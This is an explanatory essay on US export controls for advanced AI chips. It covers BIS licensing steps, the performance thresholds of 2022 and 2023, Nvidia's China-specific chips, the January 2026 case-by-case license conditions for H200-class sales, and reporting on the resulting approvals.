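# Why AI chip export controls are hard to target

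## How the controls work and the argument that they are hard to target

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers "dual-use" goods, which are commercial products that also have military, terrorist or law-enforcement applications. The first rule on AI chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered the chips, computers that contain them and certain goods for making semiconductors. Later rules have mostly widened the restrictions, and the newest took effect on November 19, 2026.

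It is still debated whether controls of this kind can stop dangerous users without also restricting everyone else. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri give reasons for doubt in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They argue that officials cannot see who holds a chip after export or what the holder does with it. They add that building a model with a given dangerous ability takes less and less hardware, so the controls have to keep expanding to remain as effective. The strength of their argument depends a good deal on how an export works in practice.

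### Chips as a point of control

An AI chip, in the sense that matters here, is a high-end data-center processor for AI work. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and which turned out to suit neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. Developers train a neural network by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, a little at a time. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of weights and the volume of data. If a training run takes C operations in total, each chip sustains r operations per second, and the developer has T seconds, then the number of chips needed is

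N = C / (r × T)

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 800 years for a training run of that size. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,200 of these chips, wired together to work as one machine. Running the finished model also takes chips, since a company with many users runs many copies at once.

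Governments can control AI chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that computing power is easy to measure, and that a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon). They also list factors that weaken the controls: progress in algorithms and hardware, narrow but dangerous models that need little computation, and the incentive to smuggle.

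Several leading chip designers, including Nvidia and AMD, are American. Much of the rest of the supply chain is in a few allied places, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the most important. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to items made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need the US government's permission to be shipped to Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States.

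### One export from start to finish

An American company that wants to sell servers full of AI chips to a data-center firm in Malaysia must follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts the seller has to establish to determine its obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project.

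The seller first classifies its product using the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. It may do this itself, though it has the right to ask BIS. If it misclassifies the product, it still needs any license the correct classification requires.

The seller next checks the destination. For most goods, the seller takes the reason for control from the list entry and checks it against a chart of countries, but some list entries name the destinations instead. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips now need a license for three groups of countries. One is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,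 citing the risk of diversion, in which a chip moves to a forbidden place or user after an export that looked legal. The Malaysian sale therefore needs a license, unless the buyer qualifies for the exclusion for companies headquartered in the US.

A license requirement makes the export illegal unless BIS approves it or an exception applies. A seller can use an exception without applying to BIS if the item, country, recipient and use all meet its conditions. Otherwise, the seller applies for a license and supplies documents about the transaction. BIS can set a presumption of approval or denial in advance. CNAS reports that under the October 2023 rules, BIS presumed approval for most countries in two of the three country groups and denial for many exports to the arms-embargoed group.

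With or without a license, the seller has to check the parties against the government's lists of restricted names and watch for what BIS calls "red flags", such as a buyer with little business background, a freight forwarder as the final destination, or a distributor who orders advanced computing equipment for an unknown owner. If a red flag appears, the seller has to inquire, and it may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. But without a red flag or an express requirement, BIS imposes no general duty to verify what the customer says. The seller can rely on the customer's account and repeat it in its own filings, so the official record of who will use the chips may be based only on the buyer's word.

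Then the servers leave. For an export from the United States, the seller or its agent files an electronic record that gives the classification, a description of the goods, and the license number or the reason no license is needed. It puts a destination control statement on the shipping papers and keeps its records for five years. **This filing is normally the last thing the US government learns about the chips.**

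The legal duties continue after that point. If the Malaysian firm sends the servers to another country, that is a reexport, and if it transfers them to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Either can require a new license. But BIS's instructions let reexporters, and firms that export from outside the United States, skip the electronic filing. BIS will learn of a resale from an honest reseller who needs a license and applies for one, but if a dishonest reseller doesn't apply, BIS can't detect the resale from a missing filing. For chips that ship directly from a factory in Asia, there may be no American export filing even for the first sale.

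Officials sometimes learn more through license conditions, inspections of some data centers, informants, or a manufacturer's report that someone asked it to repair a machine it never sold them. But these sources don't routinely show where the chips are. According to CNAS, smuggling typically starts with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, often a shell company that costs a few thousand dollars to set up.

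### Four kinds of control

The steps above mix four sorts of restriction, and they demand very different amounts of information.

An item control depends on a chip's technical properties, such as its total processing performance, the legal measure of computing power. Anyone with the data sheet can tell whether it applies before the chip leaves the factory. A destination control depends on the country receiving the chip, and the seller can generally tell from the delivery address whether it applies, at least for the first shipment. BIS combines the two for AI chips by requiring a license to send any chip above a given specification to any buyer in a given set of countries.

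End-user controls apply to the person or organization that ends up operating the chip. Their main instrument is the Entity List, which gives the names or addresses of parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. When a listed party takes part in a transaction, BIS imposes additional license requirements and withdraws most license exceptions. The list works only against names that someone has already investigated, so a newly formed company will not be on it.

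End-use controls concern what the operator does with the chip, and they place the greatest demands on the exporter. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* forbids unlicensed exports when the exporter has "knowledge" at the time that the goods are headed for a restricted use. BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and "awareness of a high probability", which officials may infer from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded or willfully avoided the facts. An exporter who made an honest effort but was deceived lacks this knowledge, so the end-use rule does not cover the sale. The November 2026 rule extends the same method to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

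The CNAS paper states that today's controls apply "in a blanket fashion, without regard to end use or end user". That overstates the law. The October 2022 rule contained end-use restrictions from the start, and Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that end-user and end-use rules cover US-origin goods even when those goods are not on the control list. The claim is better read as being about what officials can observe. The law forbids a Malaysian firm from passing chips to a Chinese military laboratory, but officials have no dependable way to notice when it happens. Ansari makes a similar point, that the controls assume someone can verify end users and end uses after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't themselves provide the means to do either.

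### The argument in four premises

Laid out in order, the reasoning of Fist, Burga and Chilukuri runs as follows.

1. After export, neither the seller nor the Commerce Department has a reliable means of knowing who possesses an AI chip or how they use it.
2. Because of this, the government applies blanket rules: it requires licenses for whole classes of chips and buyers, harmless ones included.
3. Chips and algorithms improve, so the quantity and quality of hardware needed to develop a model with a particular dangerous capability falls over time.
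4. To keep limiting access to that capability, the controls must therefore grow in scope, and they become ever more burdensome for exporters and users.

The paper lists three burdens. Companies and BIS have to process more paperwork, the controls restrict harmless users, and foreign manufacturers gain a reason to stop using American parts and tools, which would eventually weaken the leverage that makes the controls possible. The paper uses the argument to recommend building security features into the chips, so its authors have a reason to stress what ordinary licensing cannot do. This doesn't make the premises wrong, but it is a reason to check each one separately.

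The US government's lack of information about buyers only partly explains why the rules are so broad. Under a blanket license requirement, BIS can still approve one applicant and refuse another, but it has no good way to confirm afterwards that the approved applicant told the truth. More importantly, the breadth may be deliberate. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term purpose as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to get the computing power for frontier AI, "for military and civilian purposes". If Washington wants to keep frontier-scale computing from Chinese companies in general, a rule that treats them all alike suits that goal, and perfect information about each chip in Shanghai would not narrow it. Lack of information explains much better why the rules spread to Malaysia or Singapore, where the US government has no quarrel with most buyers but cannot tell which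 of them will resell.

The last two premises concern two thresholds that are easy to confuse. The capability threshold is the amount of hardware needed to build a model with a given ability, and it changes with technology. The control threshold is the chip specification, or the total computing power, above which a restriction applies, and it changes only when BIS revises it.

The training run that needed 3,200 chips would need only 1,600 if researchers found a method that halved the number of operations, and only 800 new chips if the next generation were also twice as fast. CNAS treats these two kinds of progress together, but they strain the controls in different ways. Better methods help everyone who learns of them, including developers limited to old or smuggled chips, and BIS can respond only by restricting weaker chips or smaller quantities. Faster chips do not directly help buyers who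 cannot get them, but they push more ordinary products over a fixed control threshold, so the burden grows even if BIS changes nothing. The October 2023 rules already required permission to export certain consumer graphics cards. As controls extend to weaker chips, a larger share of the customers they newly affect are harmless.

### Denying a capability or keeping a lead

The fourth premise is that the controls must grow if their purpose is to keep certain actors from getting a specific capability. Their purpose might instead be to keep the United States ahead.

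Suppose that a rival has 2,000 chips, that American developers have 20,000, and that training a model able to help design a biological weapon takes 3,200. If a better training method becomes public and cuts the requirement to 1,600, the rival can now train that model. A control meant to deny it that ability has failed, even though nobody sold or smuggled it any chips. The American lead has not changed much, because American developers still have ten times as many chips and can use the same method to train a stronger model. To restore denial, Washington would have to take chips away from the rival, which export controls cannot do. Otherwise, it would have to accept that the control had only delayed the rival. To keep the lead, Washington has to preserve the ratio of American to rival chips, and it could even allow exports of older chips as the technology advances. But the ratio would also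 shrink if the rival learned to make good chips at home.

American policy contains both aims. In 2023 BIS sought denial when it asked for technical proposals that would limit the training of large models "with capabilities of concern". Three years later, when it announced its rule on remote access, BIS (2026) called the United States "the global leader" in advanced computing and spoke of promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in a commentary for CNAS, oppose selling AI chips to China outright because sales reduce America's lead. The choice of aim depends partly on the danger being considered. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is just as dangerous if the United States has a better model, whereas relative strength matters much more in a military competition.

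### What would count for or against each premise

The claim that officials cannot see where chips go after export would be stronger if large numbers of chips had reached forbidden users and the government had found out late, or by luck, from a journalist or an informant. Cases that began with BIS's own routine data would weaken it, as would evidence that sellers can already tell where their chips are. A successful prosecution proves little by itself, because it doesn't show how many other shipments went unnoticed.

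A lack of information explains the government's blanket rules only if better information would lead it to narrow them. A working rule that treats trustworthy and untrustworthy buyers in the same country differently would support this explanation. The exclusion for American-owned buyers in the November 2026 rule is a modest example, although it sorts companies by where they are headquartered, which is fairly easy to check, and not by what they do with the chips. If Washington got reliable tracking and still refused every sale to China, that would suggest that the ban was never based on a lack of information.

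Researchers can test whether the capability threshold falls by fixing a level of performance and recording how much computation developers needed to reach it in successive years. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri rely on a projection that Paul Scharre wrote for CNAS in March 2024 rather than measuring this themselves. A steep fall on general benchmarks would support their argument, but they need a fall for dangerous capabilities, which could behave differently. Their case would also be weaker if a model that took little computation to train needed many chips to run, because control over hardware would then still limit how widely anyone could use it.

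Evidence on the final premise is the easiest to misread. The rules have grown several times since 2022, as the premise predicts, but agencies also widen rules to close loopholes, which they would do even if the hardware needed for a given capability never changed. An expansion supports the premise only if BIS made it because weaker or fewer chips had become enough for a worrying capability. The rules have also shrunk. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued four months earlier. A retreat like that refutes the premise only if the capability in question stayed out of reach afterwards. If it did not, the government had just stopped doing what Fist, Burga and Chilukuri say denial requires.

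## The chip performance limits of October 2022 and October 2023

The first US rule on AI chips relied on two specifications that a manufacturer could take from its own data sheet, and neither depended on the buyer. From October 2022, a chip needed a license for export to China or Macau if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Processing performance was the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on.

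Link speed matters because the chips in a large training run continually pass results to each other. If the links are slow, even very fast chips spend much of their time waiting. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the rule was based on the assumption that AI capability came from raw processing power and the ability to network many chips together.

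Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 GB/s, so it only just met both conditions. Its successor, the H100, exceeded both by a wide margin.

### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by designing chips that didn't meet one of them. It made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with the same processing performance for AI work but slower connections between chips. CSIS gives the connection speed as 400 GB/s for the A800 and 300 GB/s for the H800. Other published specifications give 400 GB/s for the H800, but both figures are well under the limit.

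Slower links significantly reduce a large cluster's performance, but programmers can partly compensate by having chips exchange data less often, or while they are still computing. CSIS argues that BIS put too much weight on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. It also argues that BIS underestimated how much a developer could do with a larger number of weaker chips.

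The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) came to a similar view when it revised the rule, explaining that some uncontrolled chips had turned out to offer "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The revision took effect on November 17, 2023, thirteen months after the original rule. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, Chinese companies had been free to buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the US blocked it. Some of them later trained leading models on it.

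### The 2023 formulas

BIS removed the link-speed condition from the main entry for AI chips, 3A090. (In its replies to public comments BIS wrote that it was keeping the condition, but the revised entry doesn't contain it. A limit on link speed survives only in 3A991, an entry for less sensitive electronics.) It also rewrote the measure of processing performance, because companies had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an "operation". The new definition is

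TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what it does when it trains or runs a neural network. By industry convention each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Data sheets usually include this doubling, so an exporter can multiply the advertised operations per second by the bit length.

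TPP includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest. The exporter must also use the theoretical maximum speed the manufacturer claims, excluding the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros, which advertisements often include.

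BIS then added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

Only the area of logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward performance density. BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of small chips. For example, three chips that each have a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimeters would have a combined TPP of 6,000, more than an A100, though each is far below the limit of 4,800. The 2023 rule still covers these chips because each has a performance density of 6.7.

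The revised entry has two tiers. A chip falls into the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it has either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

It falls into the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it has either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

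CSIS describes the revision as a cut in the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, which makes it sound stricter than it was. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is controlled only if its density is also high enough. The upper tier's density threshold of 5.92 corresponds to a TPP of 4,800 on a chip of about 811 square millimeters, roughly the size of an A100 or H100. In effect, the upper tier covers smaller chips that would reach a TPP of 4,800 if scaled up to that size. Chips with a TPP under 1,600 fall outside both tiers whatever their density.

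An exporter needs a license to sell upper-tier data-center chips to China, and BIS refuses applications by default. Lower-tier chips qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. To use it for a sale to China, the exporter must notify BIS beforehand and wait 25 days while officials decide whether to object.

BIS also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to 43 other countries, by CSIS's count. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. License applications for most of these countries carried a presumption of approval, but not if the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Sales to these buyers required a license almost anywhere in the world. The 2023 rule therefore combined the chip test with an ownership test, which is harder for a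 seller to apply because the seller has to find out who controls the customer.

### Four chips under the test

The values below follow from Nvidia's published specifications and the known sizes of the chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
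| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | about 64, through the computer's ordinary card slot | 1,008 |

The A100, H100, A800 and H800 all fall in the upper tier on TPP alone. The A800 and H800 have the same processing performance as the A100 and H100, and their slower links no longer exempt them. The test is too strict on one of the other two chips and too lenient on the other.

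### The RTX 4090 and harmless buyers

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card that Nvidia launched in October 2022, mainly for video games. Its TPP is higher than the A100's, but the 2022 rule didn't cover it because it lacks the fast links to other chips that the rule's second condition required. When BIS dropped that condition to catch the A800 and H800, the RTX 4090 became restricted too.

BIS had tried to protect consumer products. The 2023 rule exempts a chip if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers, but only if its TPP is below 4,800. BIS said it did not want the wider limits to cover more and more such chips over time. But a fixed ceiling cannot prevent this for long. The RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020, had a TPP of about 2,300. Its successor had more than twice that, which put it above the ceiling. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri predict that faster chips will increase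 the burden of the controls in this way.

The rule still allowed an exporter to sell the RTX 4090 to China if it had a written purchase order, notified BIS and met no objection, because consumer chips above 4,800 qualify for the same notification procedure as the lower tier. One notification can cover several shipments under the same order. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year for all the chips that qualified, and 950 hours of extra paperwork, or about 19 minutes each. That estimate leaves out the 25-day wait, the risk of refusal, and the difficulty of making sure that none of the cards go to a military user, as the exception requires. This is hard for a distributor that sells to shops rather than to the final owners.

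Some buyers use gaming cards for AI, and the RTX 4090 is fast enough to run many models and train small ones. TPP accurately measures the card's speed, but it doesn't indicate whether the card is used for gaming at home or for work in a laboratory. It also doesn't reflect the card's lack of fast links, which makes the card a poor choice for very large training runs. Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

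### The H20 and the missing measure

Nvidia also designed a new data-center chip for China, the H20. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing capacity disabled. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just over 1% below the lower tier's first limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is under the second limit of 3.2. Because BIS no longer tested link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s.

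For training, the H20 was a much weaker chip than the H800. It has 15% of the H100's TPP, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100. The density limit made this expensive, because each H20 uses as much silicon as the chip it replaces. But a company running a finished model often cares less about processing power than about memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip's memory can deliver to its processor per second. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that with too little bandwidth, a processor often sits idle while it waits for data.

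A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the chip has to read through the model's weights. Suppose that a model has 70 billion weights and each takes up one byte, so the chip has to read 70 gigabytes. If reading takes up all the time, then

- the H20 needs 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds per token, or about 57 tokens per second, and
- the H100 needs 70 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds per token, or about 48 tokens per second.

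The H20 is about 20% faster than the H100, which matches the advantage IFP reports for it in running models. But the H100 is faster when a company serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights can then be used for all of them and the processor becomes the bottleneck again. Even so, a chip with 15% of an H100's TPP can outperform it at a common and valuable job.

According to IFP, this gap mattered less when BIS first wrote the controls, because running models was then a small part of developing them. Developers now also run models to generate training data and to have them practice tasks by trial and error, and newer models give better answers when they have more computation for reasoning. The H20 therefore became more useful for building advanced AI, although the chip itself had not changed. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri argue that control thresholds become outdated because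 developers need less hardware, but in this case developers needed a different mix of hardware, and lowering the TPP limit would have been a clumsy remedy.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to AI processors. The restriction covered memory sold separately but not memory inside a finished AI chip, so suppliers could no longer sell the advanced memory to Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which contains it. IFP proposes closing this gap by either restricting data-center chips that contain controlled memory or adding memory bandwidth to the test. Neither change would have to affect gaming cards, which use cheaper and slower memory. A better choice of measure can therefore sometimes cover more of the worrying chips without restricting more harmless buyers.

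### Why BIS prefers a clear line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have controlled what buyers do with their chips instead of the chips themselves. It explained its doubts about this approach in reply to a commenter who stressed the benefits of trade with China. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and the military to share technology, which BIS said made it "much more challenging" for officials and exporters to identify purely civilian sales. A limit on chip specifications does not require them to make that distinction. BIS's explanation directly supports the CNAS paper's claim that broad rules come partly from a lack of information.

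A numerical limit is also practical because the manufacturer does the calculation once for each product, and the answer holds for every sale. BIS requires American exporters to print the classification on the commercial invoice, including whether the chip is in the upper or lower tier, so the first foreign buyer knows how the chip is classified. Clarity matters for harmless trade too. One commenter warned that smaller firms that could not understand the 2022 rule might restrict legitimate sales to be safe. BIS rejected the complaint that only specialists could follow its rules, but it did simplify the calculation.

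The end-use rule on supercomputers covers many less powerful chips bound for China, but it depends on what the exporter knows instead of a performance limit on each chip. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A commenter objected that a customer could start with a smaller system and quietly enlarge it later with parts from another supplier. BIS replied that it didn't expect exporters to collect a statement from every computer user in China.

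The drawback of a published limit is that manufacturers can design chips to fall just within it. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 was on sale for more than a year before the government acted against it, even though its public specifications showed how close it was to the limit.

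A chip just under the limit isn't always a failure of the controls, though. CSIS lists continued sales of less advanced technology to China among the controls' aims, because those sales protect the revenue of American firms. If BIS has measured the right property and chosen the right level, it meant to allow chips slightly below that level. The A800 was a clear failure by this standard, since it kept all of the A100's processing performance. The H20 is a mixed case, because BIS forced Nvidia to give up most of the chip's processing power but didn't restrict the memory bandwidth that made the chip so good at running models.

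A vaguer standard, such as a ban on any chip "useful for advanced AI", would give designers no exact limit to stay just under. But exporters would be unsure which chips it covered, and many would have to ask BIS about each product. BIS chose to keep numerical limits and review them as technology changed, so the controls' effectiveness depends on how quickly it completes those reviews.

### What happened to the H20

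In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, had about $16 billion of H20s on order. IFP estimated that this was more than 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double China's stock. The chips passed the 2023 test, but IFP argued that the sale was probably illegal under the supercomputer rule, which covers chips like the H20 through the less sensitive entry 3A991. It calculated that a site could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer, so the three companies would have needed about 500 separate data centers to stay within the law. AI companies, however, have strong reasons to concentrate their chips. IFP also inferred from Tencent's publications that the company had probably already built a cluster over the limit.

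This evidence was circumstantial, but it came from the size of the orders and the identity of the buyers, both of which Nvidia knew before it shipped anything. The H20's buyers were well known, and the government could read the chip's memory bandwidth on a data sheet. Restricting the H20 therefore did not require tracing hidden buyers through shell companies, which is the problem at the center of the CNAS argument.

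IFP urged BIS to send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter. BIS can use these letters to require a license from a particular company for a particular kind of sale, without rewriting the general rule. Shortly after IFP published its analysis in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the H20 now needed a license for China because of the supercomputer risk. The TPP and density limits did not change.

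Becher (2025) reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration reversed the restriction three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The chip's specifications did not change between April and July, so the reversal reflected a different judgment about whether China should have the chip.

Nvidia may no longer be shipping the H20 to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on November 17, 2026 that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-center products to China. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H20 and the more powerful H200, for which Washington had eased its licensing policy in January. Kress's statement appears to cover the H20, although AsiaOne names only the H200. She gave no reason and did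 not say whether the halt was permanent.

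## The January 2026 license conditions for H200-class chips sold to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed denial for upper-tier chips, so a Chinese company had almost no chance of buying Nvidia's H200 legally. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, provided that the seller certifies facts about its supply, its customer and the people who will use the chips. The government now relies on conditions on the end user and end use, but the change gave it no new way to see what happens to a chip after export.

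### What the rule changed

Case-by-case review is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Going by the manufacturers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS set the limits just above that chip's figures. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips exceed both limits. The 2023 test had no bandwidth limit.

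The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips shipped from a factory in Asia, for resales, and for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. Since Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, it must bring them to the United States before sending them to China. This detour at least gives American officials an export record and a chance to have the chips tested.

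### The nine conditions

The seller must submit its certifications with the application or commit to submitting them before export. Much of the information it certifies comes from the buyer.

| Condition | Who supplies the information | Can anyone check it after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Past US sales and the chip's specifications | The seller | Yes, from the seller's records |
| Exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for US users | The seller, as a forecast with supporting data | Partly: US customers would notice delays, but might not know the cause |
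| Exports to China and Macau stay within 50% of US sales | The seller | Yes, from shipping records |
| No military, weapons-related or blacklisted users, on site or by remote access | The seller, relying largely on the buyer | Only with evidence from inside the data center |
| The buyer screens its own customers | The buyer describes its procedures to the seller, which informs BIS | BIS has the description, but cannot see whether the buyer follows it |
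| A list of intended remote users from China and seven other places | The buyer, through the seller | Only by comparing the list with the buyer's real customers |
| A cloud firm will not pass trained models to undisclosed users, or give forbidden ones access to them | The buyer, through the seller | Hardly, since anyone with access can copy a model |
| Physical security at the site | The seller, relying on the buyer | Only by visiting |
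| An independent laboratory confirms the chip's specifications | The laboratory, before shipment | Yes, by testing a chip again |

For each chip model, the volume cap limits the total TPP exported to China and Macau to half the total shipped to American users since the model's first commercial US shipment. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s in the United States since launch, it could send one million to China. Such a cap protects a lead without denying any particular capability. One million H200s would be roughly 300 times the 3,200 chips needed for a 90-day training run at the EU's threshold.

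The laboratory test is the strictest of the conditions. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample of each shipment, but it must choose the sample itself. The test confirms what the chip can do, which is not what makes the controls hard to target.

Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the buyer's promises by any methods it deems appropriate. This permits an inspection after delivery but doesn't require one. The rule also doesn't require the buyer to report who actually uses the chips once they are running, although BIS could add that requirement to an individual license. In practice, an inspector in China would need the cooperation of the Chinese authorities.

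BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems too short for a seller to investigate a foreign data center's customers. The estimate fits a process in which the seller collects statements and passes them on.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou wants 5,000 H200s. It tells Nvidia that it will rent them to game studios, banks and online shops. In fact, it plans to rent 1,000 of them to a contractor that writes targeting software for the Chinese military.

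Nvidia, as the applicant, uses its own records to show that the order fits under the cap and will not delay American customers' orders. The cloud company sends Nvidia a description of its customer screening and physical security, along with a list of intended renters. Nvidia forwards these to BIS and confirms that no military user will have access to the chips.

If the list includes the contractor, the application may be denied. BIS and the other reviewing agencies can check the name against the Entity List, and even if the contractor isn't on it, they may recognize from its business that it is a military end user. The list of remote users is therefore the one condition that could expose the plan before export, but it works only if the company is honest or careless enough to name the contractor, and this company leaves it out.

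BIS approves the license, the laboratory tests its sample, and the chips go to Hangzhou. Two months later the contractor logs in. No chip moves, so there is no new export filing and nothing for a customs officer to stop. The cloud company has broken its promise to keep military users out, and it breaks another if it lets the contractor take away a trained model. The company's customer screening would help if the contractor had lied about who it was, but it does nothing here because the company is in on the plan.

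After delivery, the US government depends on the firm's word or on luck, such as a former employee who talks or a research paper in which the contractor mentions its hardware. The case is even harder if everything in the cloud company's application was true when it applied, and it took on the contractor a year later because business was slow.

### Approvals in 2026

BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS may have refused the rest, or the sellers may have withdrawn their applications or still been waiting for a decision. The figures cover December 2025 through May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for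 the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The January rule does not automatically exclude them, because its conditions refer to the Entity List and to BIS's own definitions of military users, not to the Pentagon's list. BIS also could not always have considered the listing when it reviewed licenses. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

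Some less famous companies are more troubling. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of a New York Times investigation, describe New Matrix, a company that passed the Commerce Department's review and got permission to build H200s into AI computers. The company was 17 months old, and the reporters found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling at its registered address in Beijing. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), corporate records connect two of its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024, and two analysts believed that New Matrix may be a front. The reporters had earlier found an apparently unused office at a second approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. None of this proves that either company misused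 a chip. BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers.

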